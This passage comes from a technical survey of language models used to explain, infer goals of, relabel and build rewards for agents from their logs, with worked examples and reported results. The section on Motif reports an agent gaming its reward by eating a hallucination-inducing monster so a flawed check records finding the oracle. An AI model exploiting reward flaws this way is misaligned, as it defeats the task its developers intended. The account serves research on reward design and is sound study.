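Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rank explanations from all four annotators in this game and two others, Pacman and a small grid world called BabyAI. It usually ranked the path explanations first, including those by the smaller models. One exception was in Pacman, where it ranked GPT-4's explanations for correctness and put the one from the prompt with no behaviour information first 40% of the time and the path explanation first 32% of the time. Two changes to the format of the search-and-rescue prompts made little difference to the rankings.

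### What readers made of the explanations

The paper's main text and appendix give different figures for how much path explanations improved the odds of predicting the agent's next move in the user study. In the main text, the odds with path explanations are about 4 times those with no explanation, 14 times those with raw-pair explanations and 18 times those with the decision path in template sentences. In the appendix, the figures are 14 for no explanation, 18 for raw pairs and 4 for the template. Path explanations are significantly better than all three alternatives in both versions. Their lead over the template suggests that the language model itself helped, since both start from the same rules.

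Participants predicted about as well with path explanations as with those written by a human expert. The test depended on only 16 cases in which one explanation led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants still preferred the expert's explanations.

Users had no clear preference between path and raw-pair explanations, although the raw-pair ones were much less useful for prediction. A developer choosing between the two would therefore learn very little about which was right by asking users which they liked.

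Participants also marked anything in an explanation that they thought was false. The odds that they marked something were 1.62 times as high when the explanation contained an invented fact, but chance could easily produce that difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers need to stop the model from inventing facts. The estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range of about 0.3 to 10. The participants were also university students, mostly unfamiliar with the game before a short tutorial. Even so, the result gives no reason to rely on readers to catch invented facts.

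### When the tree is a poor copy

A decision path is useful only if the tree behaves like the agent for roughly the right reasons. In the search-and-rescue game, the trees chose the same action as the agent 83% to 96% of the time for search and rescue agents, and always for fixed agents. Agreement was lower in the other games, at 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI. All these agents followed hand-written rules, and a large neural network could be harder to copy.

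Zhang and colleagues explain a move only when the tree picks the same move as the agent. In BabyAI, this would leave about a quarter of moves unexplained. These would probably be mostly moves where the agent's behaviour is hardest to reduce to simple rules, because that is where a tree tends to fail. Evaluators may be especially interested in those moves.

The filter also passes moves that the tree predicts correctly but for the wrong reason. Suppose a tree copied from the maze's key-collector relies on whether a closed chest is in view. At step 14 the tree and the agent both go east, so the move passes the filter, and the annotator wrongly explains that the agent needs a key for the chest. Some moves will also match by chance. A BabyAI agent has only three possible actions, so a tree that guessed at random would agree with it a third of the time.

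The method also requires someone to break the state down into features, such as "this room contains rubble", because the tree cannot work directly from images. Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the tree with a model that extracts features itself, but they did not test one.

In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the user's question and picks a suitable explanation tool. The tools can report which variables mattered most to an action, what outcome to expect from it, or what would have happened under a different action or policy. Such tools generally require the trained agent or a simulation of its environment, so they suit developers better than outsiders who have only a log.

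### Summaries of a whole policy

People often want to know how an agent behaves in general, which they would have to piece together from explanations of single moves. SySLLM, a system built by Admoni and colleagues, summarizes the agent's whole policy. For each agent in MiniGrid, a set of small grid games, it records 50 runs, captions every step and gives GPT-4 Turbo a prompt containing general instructions, a description of the task, the captioned log and directions for the answer.

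When the log is too long for one prompt, the model summarises it in parts and then summarises the summaries. Because its output varies, it writes several versions of each summary. The system converts each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures how far each list is from the average, and keeps the version with the median distance. This is meant to avoid choosing a version that is unusual or too general.

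The annotator has already been told some of what it reports. The log includes the rewards and the prompt describes the task's objectives, so when a summary states that an agent opens the red door before the blue one to collect more reward, the annotator only has to get the order of the doors from the agent's behaviour.

Graduate students who had trained similar agents watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries, which were used to check the language model's. The model's summaries covered an average of 84% of the students' points, and the students' summaries supported 84% of the model's points, counting partial matches as half. Coverage was lowest, at 69%, for an agent that had learned to fetch a key and unlock a door efficiently. One of the model's mistakes was the claim that an agent frequently checked for walls, which every student rejected.

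Agreement with experts shows that a summary describes the behaviour as a knowledgeable person would, but it is weaker evidence that the summary is right about the agent's goals. One agent played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, by acting at random, so it had no strategy. Its summary nevertheless described a "poor survival strategy" and a failure to learn from mistakes, as though the agent were trying to survive. That summary had the highest precision of any in the evaluation, 93%. In MiniGrid, however, the model described a random agent as having no clear strategy.

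Admoni and colleagues then compared the summaries with video highlights, a standard method that picks out important and varied moments from an agent's runs. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text. One wrote that the agent in the video seemed to turn corners at random and that the summary explained why. But the text gave participants no significant advantage when they had to match a summary or a set of highlights to one of three videos of different agents. For one of the three agents, the text made them more confident without making them significantly more accurate.

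*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026), an outline of doctoral research that includes this work, observes that explanations become harder to check for faithfulness as they become more abstract and fluent. Verifying "the agent prioritises keys" requires checking many runs and deciding what would count as evidence against it, whereas "the agent moved east at step 14" can be verified in a moment.

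### Thought completion for recorded computer use

Developers who train agents to operate computers ask language models for reasons on a much larger scale. Many of these agents write brief reasoning before each click or keystroke, so their developers want training examples that include it. Recordings of people at work contain the clicks and keystrokes but not the reasoning. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) uses a language model to write the reasoning afterwards and calls this thought completion.

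They used it to train an agent called PC Agent-E. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to YouTube tutorial videos, and *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to recordings of experts using 87 desktop applications. The three projects give the annotator different inputs.

| | PC Agent-E | VideoAgentTrek | CUA-Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
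| Is the action shown? | Yes, as recorded | Yes, as another model inferred it from the video | Yes, as recorded |
| Are later screens shown? | No | Yes, the screen just after the action, if available | Unclear for the thought; a separate reflection covers the outcome |
| Other context | Task, up to 50 earlier steps and the thoughts written for them | Narration from a minute before to a minute after | Task |
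| Change in task success | 14.9% to 17.2% | 9.3% to 15.8%, from the video data as a whole | None reported |

He and colleagues began with 312 recordings, which two people made in a day. For each action, Claude received the screenshot from that moment, with red marks showing where the person had clicked. The prompt told it to write in the first person as if thinking in real time, to leave out hindsight and never to mention the red marks. Claude therefore knew the action but had to write as if it had not yet been chosen. Claude also received its own earlier thoughts, which keeps the account consistent but can carry a mistaken guess about the person's plan from one step to the next. The stated goal could also contain hindsight, because the people making the recordings could rewrite the task description afterwards to match what they had done.

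Training a model on these recordings and thoughts raised its success rate on a benchmark of 141 Windows tasks from 14.9% to 17.2%, or about three more tasks. He and colleagues then had Claude suggest nine alternative actions for each recorded step. Training on all of these as well raised the success rate to 36.0%, slightly above Claude's own 32.6%. Claude wrote its reasoning before choosing each extra action, so this larger gain did not come from explaining actions that a person had already taken.

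VideoAgentTrek starts with less information, because a YouTube video contains no record of clicks or keystrokes. Lu and colleagues trained one model to detect actions from changes on the screen and another to work out details such as where the click landed or what the person typed. In a test on annotated recordings, the first model found 70% of the actions, and 88% of its detections were correct. When people checked 500 of the second model's outputs on new videos, 66% were right, with accuracy of 71% for clicks but only 36% for key presses. GPT-5 then explained each action it was given, including incorrect ones that nobody had performed, and its instructions told it to avoid hedging.

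Tutorial makers often say what they are doing and why, so their narration is the best evidence of intent in any of the three projects. However, the prompt describes speech as a weak hint and instructs GPT-5 to rely on the screens when the two conflict. GPT-5 must also summarize what changed on the screen, which the demonstrator could not have seen before acting.

Lu and colleagues generated 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos and trained a model first on those steps and then on human demonstrations. On OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 desktop tasks, the model completed 14.1% of tasks with a limit of 20 steps per task and 15.8% with a limit of 50. A model trained only on the human demonstrations completed about 9.3% under both limits. The improvement could come from the extra screens and actions, from the thoughts, or from both. Neither He and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report training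 an agent on the same actions without the thoughts, so how much the thoughts help has not been measured.

CUA-Suite has the longest annotations, averaging 497 words per step. They follow a procedure from *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and consist of a description of the screen, a thought, a description of the action and a reflection on its outcome. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) similarly splits the task between two models. One describes the screen, and the other combines that description with notes on memory and progress to write a thought that simulates the agent's reasoning.

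Nayak and colleagues have not reported training an agent on their annotations, but they tested an existing one, OpenCUA-32B, on their tasks. Human reviewers judged 86% of its actions to be the right kind of action for the step. When an action required a particular spot on the screen, the agent hit the right element only 52% of the time. Better reasons may do little to improve that accuracy, since He and colleagues found that PC Agent-E had improved mainly at planning, with no significant gain in clicking the right place.

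## Inferring goals and subgoals from a run

A goal has to fit a whole run, including its detours, and not just one action as a rationale does. An annotator can read the run and name the goal directly, or it can list several possible goals and judge how well each explains the actions. Developers who want training data often just name something the agent achieved, whether or not it was trying to.

### Asking for the goal

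In 2023, Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4 multiple-choice questions about simulated agents in MiniGrid. Each prompt described the grid, the agent, what the agent could see and its task, then listed its actions. Given an unfinished run and a list of subgoals, GPT-4 picked the agent's next subgoal 91% of the time, or 96% with a worked example in the prompt. It struggled to tell from a complete run whether the agent preferred some objects to others.

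The subgoal question is probably easier because the list limits the answers to a few sensible next steps. To recognise a preference, an annotator has to compare what the agent took with what it could have taken but didn't. GPT-4 was also wrong 17% of the time about which object was nearest to the agent at the end of a run, so some errors about goals may have come from errors about positions. Current models are much stronger, but asking a few factual questions about the log is still an easy way to catch such mistakes.

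Direct answers can also be wrong in a consistent direction. MMToM-QA is a benchmark of questions about people searching for things in a simulated apartment. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 34% on the benchmark's 300 questions about goals, and 2.7% on questions where the person's beliefs change during the search. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4 scored far lower, so it was probably making the same mistake repeatedly.

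Gusmão and colleagues ask the annotator for a probability for each candidate goal, which shows how sure it is. But the annotator still weighs all the evidence itself, and nobody can check the steps.

### Weighing several goals with Bayes' rule

Cognitive scientists model how people infer each other's goals as Bayesian inverse planning, which works backward from an agent's actions to its goal, assuming the agent acts more or less rationally. Researchers used to list the possible goals by hand for every new setting and program how an agent with each goal would behave, but a language model can now do both.

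Suppose an annotator considers three hypotheses about the agent in the maze: it opens chests, it collects keys, or it wanders. In the log, the agent takes a key, then walks past a closed chest to take a second key.

| | Open chests | Collect keys | Wander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability of taking the first key | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Posterior after the first key | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
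| Probability of passing the chest for a second key | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Posterior after the second key | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

For chests, the prior times the two probabilities is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.024. The same calculation gives 0.168 for keys and 0.006 for wandering. Dividing each by their total, 0.198, gives the bottom row.

Like the move east at step 14, taking the first key doesn't help show whether the agent's goal is chests or keys, and it is evidence only against wandering. An action helps distinguish between hypotheses only when their predictions about it differ, so a single detour past a chest can be more informative than a long log of moves that both hypotheses predict.

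The result depends heavily on the estimate that a chest-opener with a key in hand would pass a closed chest only 5% of the time. That estimate assumes that the agent has noticed the chest. To drop the assumption, the formula has to include the agent's beliefs. For one step, it is

P(g | s, a) ∝ P(g) Σ P(a | b, g) P(b | b′, o) P(o | s) P(b′)

Here g is the goal, s the state and a the action. The agent starts with belief b′, makes an observation o, and forms a new belief b. The new belief and the goal together determine how likely each action is. The sum covers every combination of b′, o and b, because the observer sees none of them. A longer run adds the same terms for each step.

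Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent overlooked the chest, and that a chest-opener that overlooked it would take the second key 70% of the time. The 0.05 in the table then becomes 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.375, and the posterior becomes 0.51 for chests, 0.47 for keys and 0.02 for wandering. The same two actions now provide almost no evidence about whether the agent's goal is chests or keys.

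Even when the arithmetic is right, small errors in the annotator's ratings compound. If it overrates one hypothesis by 10% at every step, it will have inflated that hypothesis's odds about 117-fold after fifty steps. The true goal may also be missing from the fixed list of candidates. If every hypothesis makes the log very unlikely, the total before division will be very small, which is a sign that the list may need another entry.

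### AutoToM

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, use a language model for nearly every part of this process, including the choice of what to put in the formula. Their program answers a question about someone's mental state as follows:

1. The language model identifies the mental state in question and writes a timeline of situations, actions and remarks.
2. Starting with only the last step, it proposes the smallest set of mental variables that might answer the question. These can include a goal, a belief, an observation and, when one agent reasons about another, beliefs about beliefs.
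3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable and drops those that fit the situation badly.
4. It estimates each probability in the formula, and the program combines them.
5. The program scores the result. If the score is too low, it adds whichever variable raises the score most. If that is not enough, it includes an earlier step and tries again.

The score is −H − 0.02n, where n is the number of mental variables and H = −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the answer. Entropy is highest when all answers are equally likely. The program stops at a score of −0.693, the value for a fair coin toss with no mental variables.

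In one example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The program estimates whether she believes the roses are fresh. With only her observation and belief as variables, it gives a probability of 0.50 and a score of −0.733. It then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, along with her action. This raises the probability to 0.97 and the score to −0.195, so the program stops.

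The threshold is low enough that, with two possible answers and three variables, the program can stop once one answer reaches about 67%. In the maze, looking at the second key alone with the priors above would give 78% to collecting keys and 11% to each alternative. The score would be −0.70, just short of the threshold, so the program would go on to consider the agent's beliefs or the first key. A good score means only that the answer is decisive, and the program then stops without checking earlier steps that might contradict it.

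Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested AutoToM on five benchmarks, mostly computer-generated stories with multiple-choice questions. Using GPT-4o to make its estimates, AutoToM answered 80.9% of the questions correctly, against 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. On MMToM-QA's questions about goals, AutoToM scored 62.3% and GPT-4o scored 32.3%. AutoToM scored 88.7% on the same benchmark's questions about beliefs, so goals were harder to infer than beliefs even with the formula.

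Using only the last step of each story cut overall accuracy to 68.7%. Using every step also lowered it, to 78.0%, and nearly doubled the text the model had to process. Zhang, Jin and colleagues attribute this drop to distracting information, though errors that multiply over many steps could also lower accuracy.

The automatic choice of variables sometimes leaves out something useful. A version that always included goals, beliefs and observations scored 79.8% on MMToM-QA, against 75.5% for the full method, although it did worse overall. The probability estimates can also be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. This is a serious weakness for checking AI agents, since an evaluator will often want to distinguish an agent's stated goal from a very similar one.

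### Estimating probabilities before seeing the action

AutoToM shows the language model the agent's action and has it estimate how likely that action was. LLM-augmented inverse planning (LAIP), a method from Gelpí and colleagues, withholds the action until the model has made its estimates. For each hypothesis, the model takes the agent's point of view and assigns a probability to every available action. The program then looks up the agent's actual choice and applies Bayes' rule. As in SynthesizeMe, the annotator can't work backwards from an action it hasn't seen.

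One test of LAIP uses a story about lunch. An agent starts in a room where it can see an open Chinese restaurant. It walks on until it sees a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, turns back and eats Chinese food. The walk makes sense only if the agent wanted Japanese food and believed that the Japanese restaurant would be open, although its last action alone suggests that it likes Chinese food best.

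GPT-4o generated 20 hypotheses about the agent's food preferences, each with a starting probability of 5%. LAIP raised the probability of the correct hypothesis, that the agent preferred Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican, to 48.4%. GPT-4o assigned it 1.2% when prompted directly and 11.9% when prompted to follow LAIP's steps in a single answer. With two other prompting methods, the estimated probability that the agent preferred Chinese food increased. When the agent made the same moves in a version of the story where the Japanese restaurant was open, LAIP assigned the same hypothesis only 0.3%.

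A further experiment tested seven language models on ten different routes. When a program did the arithmetic, the results from all seven models correlated significantly with those of an ideal Bayesian observer, and the correlation for GPT-4o was 0.94. When the models received the same kind of probabilities and had to apply Bayes' rule themselves, the correlation was significant only for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. The ideal observer is built on assumptions, such as a 95% chance that any restaurant is open and a 1% chance of a random move, so a high correlation partly reflects the language model making the same assumptions.

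MMToM-QA's goal questions are harder because there are more possible goals and actions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each type of question.

| | True belief | False belief | Updated belief | Future actions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.8 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 68.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 48.0 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 42.7 | 34.0 |
| LAIP with GPT-4 | 78.4 | 46.6 | 80.4 | 64.3 | 67.5 |

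LAIP removes the consistent mistake on updated beliefs and outscores people on them, but it helps very little when the person is mistaken about where things are. An agent with such a false belief looks for what it wants in the wrong place, so an annotator that gets the belief wrong will get the goal wrong too.

Some actions should not change the annotator's opinion of an agent's goals. In another of Gelpí and colleagues' tests, a simulated office worker named Alice likes Thai and Indian food but can choose it at only one of four meals. Illness, her location or a lack of options explains what she eats at the other three. LAIP assigned 37.1% probability to the two hypotheses that matched her tastes, while direct questioning assigned them 4.7% and put 62.2% on a liking for plain or comfort food. Every hypothesis predicts that someone who is ill will eat plain food, so eating it is not evidence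 of her tastes. Logs of AI agents contain similar cases, such as an agent using the only tool available.

An annotator can also predict behaviour instead of stating probabilities. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that assembles blocks with a person whose target shape it cannot see. A language model predicts what the person would do under each of four possible targets, then compares the predictions with the person's actual moves. The average probability of the true target rose after each update, and teams finished in 5.2 steps on average, against 6.4 without the inference. But only five people took part, and the true target was always one of the four the robot considered.

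### Inferring a program instead of a goal

Some behaviour is easier to describe as a routine than as the pursuit of a goal. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, give the example of a pedestrian at a crossing. A driver can predict what the pedestrian will do from the rule "wait for the green light, then go", without knowing where they are heading. Their method, ROTE, has a language model write many short Python programs that might have produced the log, then uses Bayes' rule to weigh them:

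P(λ | log) ∝ P(λ) Π P(aᵢ | oᵢ, λ)

λ is a program, and the product covers every observation oᵢ and action aᵢ in the log. A program always chooses a single action. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others, so one unusual move does not rule a program out. It can also replace unlikely programs with new ones. To predict the next action, it runs the best programs and weights their answers by probability.

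In the maze, one program might be "if a key is in view, go to the nearest key; otherwise go to a chest". Another might be "if holding a key and a closed chest is in view, go to the chest; otherwise go to a key". With four possible moves and ε at 0.1, each observed move that only one program predicts multiplies the odds in favour of that program by 27. Neither program includes a description of what the agent values. ROTE therefore avoids splitting the agent into a reward and a planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of behaviour can determine that split.

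Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where agents move coloured blocks. Ten hand-written programs controlled the agents in one test, and people acted out the same ten routines in another. ROTE predicted both kinds of agent better than AutoToM, direct questioning and a neural network trained to imitate the agents. It was about as accurate as people making the same predictions. The programs ROTE inferred from 20 steps of an agent's behaviour could also predict the agent's next ten moves in a new layout, though less accurately than in the original one.

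People were still much better at predicting some routines, including one that moved all the pink blocks to a corner. Behaviour like this is most naturally described by its goal. In a simulated household where language-model agents did chores, ROTE again predicted best, but it did worse when Jha and colleagues forced its programs into a strict sequence of states. They suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

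The comparison scored only predicted actions, so it does not show which method is better at naming goals. AutoToM also had to use language models with 8 to 16 billion parameters, far smaller than the models in its own tests. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that ROTE does not infer beliefs or goals. An evaluator who reads "go to the nearest key" in a program would need to make a further inference to conclude that the agent values keys.

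### Naming a goal that the run achieved

Training data must pair instructions with runs that carry them out. Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 reinforcement learning method, produces such pairs from failed runs by replacing the goal the agent missed with the state it reached. Language models made it possible to write the replacement goal as an ordinary instruction.

In *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024), a language model first explored a website without instructions. The same model, given a different prompt, then read the run and wrote an instruction to match. With a third prompt, it tried to follow that instruction, which produced a cleaner run to label. The cycle repeated up to five times, stopping once the model, given another prompt, judged that the run and the instruction matched. Adding the resulting examples to an agent's prompt raised its average score on ten difficult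 web tasks from 46.8 to 61.0. With only one round of labelling, the score was 53.0.

Many of the labels were wrong. When Murty and colleagues checked the examples by hand and removed the runs that did not carry out their instructions, performance rose by another 7 points. But in one comparison, examples with shuffled labels still helped a little, and correct labels added only another 0.8 points.

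AgentHER, the method that Ding applied to the supplier search, changes only the instruction and leaves the run as it was. A new instruction is a valid hindsight goal if it meets two conditions:

- The observations in the run support every factual claim that the instruction implies.
- Two independent language models each report at least a set level of confidence that the run successfully carries out the instruction.

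The process first discards runs with serious reasoning errors or nothing worth saving. A language model lists what the remaining runs achieved, and GPT-4o mini turns each list into a natural-sounding request of similar difficulty to the original. GPT-4o mini is also the first judge, so it evaluates its own output. The second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, comes from a different developer and reads the run itself. Unless both judges approve, GPT-4o mini can try again, up to three attempts in all.

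A fallback can also accept an instruction based only on the first judge's verdict, at 80% of the usual confidence. An instruction accepted this way does not meet Ding's own definition.

On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, AgentHER kept 71.5% of 3,000 failed runs. Human raters considered 97.1% of a sample of its labels valid with two judges, compared with 94.1% with one. On ToolBench, which tests the use of online tools, they considered 96.0% valid with two judges. Using Qwen for the second check was better than using the same model twice, probably because two different models are less likely to make the same mistake. The filter also rejected many usable labels, since raters considered 38.7% of the rejected WebArena labels valid.

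Adding the relabelled runs to the training data raised success rates by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successful runs alone, across four models and both benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on WebArena, the rate rose from 17.8% to 26.5%. Replacing the new instructions with random ones gave 20.4%, so most of the gain depended on the labels being right.

Whether a hindsight goal is valid does not depend on what the agent was trying to do, so saying that an agent achieved a goal is a much weaker claim than saying it pursued that goal. If an agent trying to open chests in the maze runs out of time while holding three keys, two perfect judges would approve both "collect three keys" and "collect three keys without opening a chest". They would also approve "visit the north-east corner" if the agent happened to pass through it, even though none of these was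 the agent's goal.

The mismatch between the new instruction and the agent's original goal can be visible in the run. AgentHER keeps the agent's written thoughts along with its actions, so a run given a new instruction that mentions no price cap could still contain a thought about staying under one. This may do little harm in training, but an evaluator who took the new instruction for the agent's goal would be contradicting the log.

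Evidence that an agent pursued a goal has to show that its choices depended on that goal, as when the agent passes a chest to reach a key. A hindsight label can be one of the hypotheses in a Bayesian comparison, but it is bound to fit the run because the annotator wrote it after seeing the outcome. The run could have ended in thousands of ways, so a goal as specific as "finish on exactly this square" needs a very low prior.

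### Cutting a run into subgoals

A subgoal needs a boundary as well as a name. The boundary is easy to find in the maze because "the agent holds a key" is false at step 14 and true at step 15. Recordings of computer use can contain hundreds of actions with no such obvious marker.

*UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) describes an agent that learns office procedures from recordings by people or other agents. A vision-language model first annotates each step with the state of the screen, the intent, the action and how to find the action's target. It then divides the recording into a few subtasks, each with a short goal, a list of actions and a completion criterion that can be checked on the screen. In one example, building a feature for a simple game took 323 actions, which the model grouped into seven subtasks. One of these is complete when the game's script contains certain code and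 a settings panel shows the right file.

The completion criterion can be used to check a cut. If the criterion already holds before the subtask begins, or does not hold when the subtask ends, the boundary or the description is wrong. When the agent later follows the procedure, it moves to the next subtask only when it judges that the live screen meets the criterion. On 33 office tasks, the agent's success rate was 17.2% with no recording and 35.4% with one recording of the same task. This gain shows that the divided recordings are useful, but not that the cuts fall where the original performer's subgoals changed.

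Asking the annotator to predict the next subgoal is a stricter check. An evaluator can hide everything after a proposed cut and ask what subgoal comes next, as Ma and colleagues did, then see whether the agent pursued it. If the annotator can name a subgoal only after seeing the agent reach it, the label relies on hindsight.

Comparing several runs also helps, because a state that appears in many successful runs is more likely to be a real requirement of the task than one that appears in a single run. During training, *UI-Mate* can use a language model to extract milestones from runs that a program has confirmed as successful. The model merges equivalent milestones and keeps alternative routes separate. It then matches each failed run to the closest successful route and marks each milestone as completed, attempted without success, not attempted or unnecessary on that route.

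These milestones describe what the task requires, which may differ from what a particular agent is trying to do. If the method compared the run of an agent that collects keys with successful chest-opening runs, it would mark "hold a key" as completed and "open the chest" as not attempted. Both marks would be accurate, but together they would make the agent look as if it had been trying to open the chest and stopped halfway.

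## Inferring a reward from a log

"Assigning a reward" can mean two things. If the task is known, an annotator can score how well each step serves it. If nobody knows what the agent is trying to do, the annotator has to find the rule that the agent's behaviour follows.

Suppose the key-collector in the maze walks past a closed chest to pick up a second key. An annotator that scores steps for the task of opening chests should give this step a low score, because the agent already has a key. An annotator that infers the agent's own reward should conclude that the agent's reward for the second key was high. Both scores can be right, but they are easy to confuse because each is a number beside a step and they mostly agree when a competent agent pursues its stated goal. An evaluator who suspects that an agent has the wrong objective needs to infer the agent's own reward, but most published systems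 score steps for a known task.

Either kind of reward can take the form of a fitted number, a program or a written description.

### Preferences between events

Judging which of two events is better is often easier than scoring each one. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) therefore used comparisons to build a reward for NetHack, a dungeon game. The game prints a short message, such as "The door opens.", on 10% to 20% of its screens. They collected these messages from games played by an agent at different stages of its training, then showed them in pairs to Llama 2, Meta's language model. For each pair, the model wrote a summary of relevant facts about NetHack, compared the two messages and chose the first, the second or neither.

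A small neural network r then learned to turn each message into a number. It used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn choices into scores, in which the probability of preferring message a to message b is

P(a ≻ b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b))

Training adjusts r to minimise the loss

L = −E[1(y=1) log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) + 1(y=2) log P(o₂ ≻ o₁) + 1(y=∅) log √(P(o₁ ≻ o₂) P(o₂ ≻ o₁))]

Here o₁ and o₂ are the two observations, y is the annotator's choice, and ∅ means that it chose neither. Each 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so only one of the three terms is nonzero for any pair. Suppose the network gives an opening door a reward 1 point higher than a bump into a wall. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers the door is then 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the door and 1.31 if it chose the wall. If it chose neither, the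 loss is lowest when the two observations have equal rewards.

Before training an agent on these numbers, Klissarov and colleagues set the low ones to zero. They also shrank the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same game, so the agent would gain little by repeating one event.

An agent trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. The method also made progress on tasks that give a reward only when the agent reaches the third or fourth level of the dungeon, where agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded. This is probably because the annotator favours events that tend to lead to progress, such as a door opening, so the agent gets useful feedback long before it gets any task reward.

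The logged agents were not pursuing this reward, since their training had rewarded only the game score. The data also contained no actions from which to infer an aim. Klissarov and colleagues could change the reward without changing the log. When they told the annotator to prefer agents that maximise their gold, the resulting agent collected 106% more gold than one trained with a prompt that gave no hints. Telling the annotator to prefer combat raised the number of monsters killed by 150%. The reward therefore reflects the prompt and the annotator's prior about good play.

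### Dreaming of the oracle

The hardest NetHack task rewards the agent for finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level of the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. An agent trained on both the task's reward and the annotator's reward succeeded in about 30% of games, but it almost never left the first level.

The agent had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. It killed and ate the mold. While hallucinating, it saw other monsters as characters from elsewhere in the game, so it approached one without attacking and waited for it to look like the oracle. The environment checked only what the nearby character looked like, so it recorded a success.

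An agent trained on the task's reward alone did not find this trick, and one trained on the annotator's reward alone generally played sensibly. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", where two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour can produce unacceptable behaviour together. Here, the agent learned to survive and fight from the annotator's reward, and those skills let it exploit a flaw in the task's reward.

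Rewording the annotator's prompt, while keeping nearly the same meaning, produced an agent that went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The two prompts had led to similar scores on the ordinary game, so a developer who tested them only there would not have known that one of them would lead to cheating.

### Rewards written as code

The reward in *Motif* is a neural network, so a person can find out what it pays for only by giving it messages and comparing the results. Researchers therefore began asking language models to write rewards as programs. One early example was Eureka, also from 2023, which improved its programs by training agents on them and measuring the results with the true reward. GRACE, from Sapora and colleagues, needs only recordings of an expert and some contrasting runs. It has three phases:

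1. A language model reads a sample of the expert's runs and writes a first set of reward programs, each of which takes a state and returns a number. An agent that acts at random supplies "negative" runs for contrast.
2. An evolutionary search improves the programs. It repeatedly picks one, favouring those with high fitness, and shows the language model its source code along with some states that it scored badly. The model rewrites the code to fix the errors, and the search keeps the best programs.
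3. A new agent trains on the best program for a limited time. Its runs join the negative set, since they may reveal ways to earn the reward without doing what the expert did. The search then starts again.

The fitness of a program r is

f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_negative[log(1 − D(s))]

with D(s) = exp r(s) / (exp r(s) + π(a|s)). D(s) acts as an estimate of the probability that state s came from the expert, and π(a|s) is the learning agent's probability of taking the action. If that probability is 0.25, a reward of 2 makes D about 0.97 and a reward of −4 makes it about 0.07. Fitness is therefore high when expert states earn large rewards and negative states earn small ones.

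Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, the family of small grid worlds. Eight expert runs and eight negative runs per level were enough to find programs that scored every expert state above every negative state, even in runs not used in the search. Agents trained on these programs did at least as well on every level as agents trained with GAIL, an older method that received 2,000 expert runs per level. GAIL trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and uses its output as the reward.

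The next tests were in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents control the joints of simulated bodies. The table shows each agent's average return, where return is the total true reward the agent earned. PPO is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, trained here directly on the true reward. AIRL is related to GAIL and is designed to recover rewards that transfer to new conditions.

| | PPO, true reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 10 runs | GAIL, 200 runs | AIRL, 200 runs |
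|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE beat GAIL with 10 runs on all four bodies. With 200 runs, GAIL and AIRL clearly beat GRACE on Humanoid, which has the largest state. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model could not interpret such long lists of numbers. On Walker, GRACE's standard deviation was close to 600, which is too large to rank it against the 200-run methods.

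### A program that recognises the expert

Sapora and colleagues describe GRACE as recovering the reward behind the expert's behaviour, but its fitness formula only measures how well a program distinguishes the expert's states from the negative ones. Many programs can do this without rewarding what the expert values.

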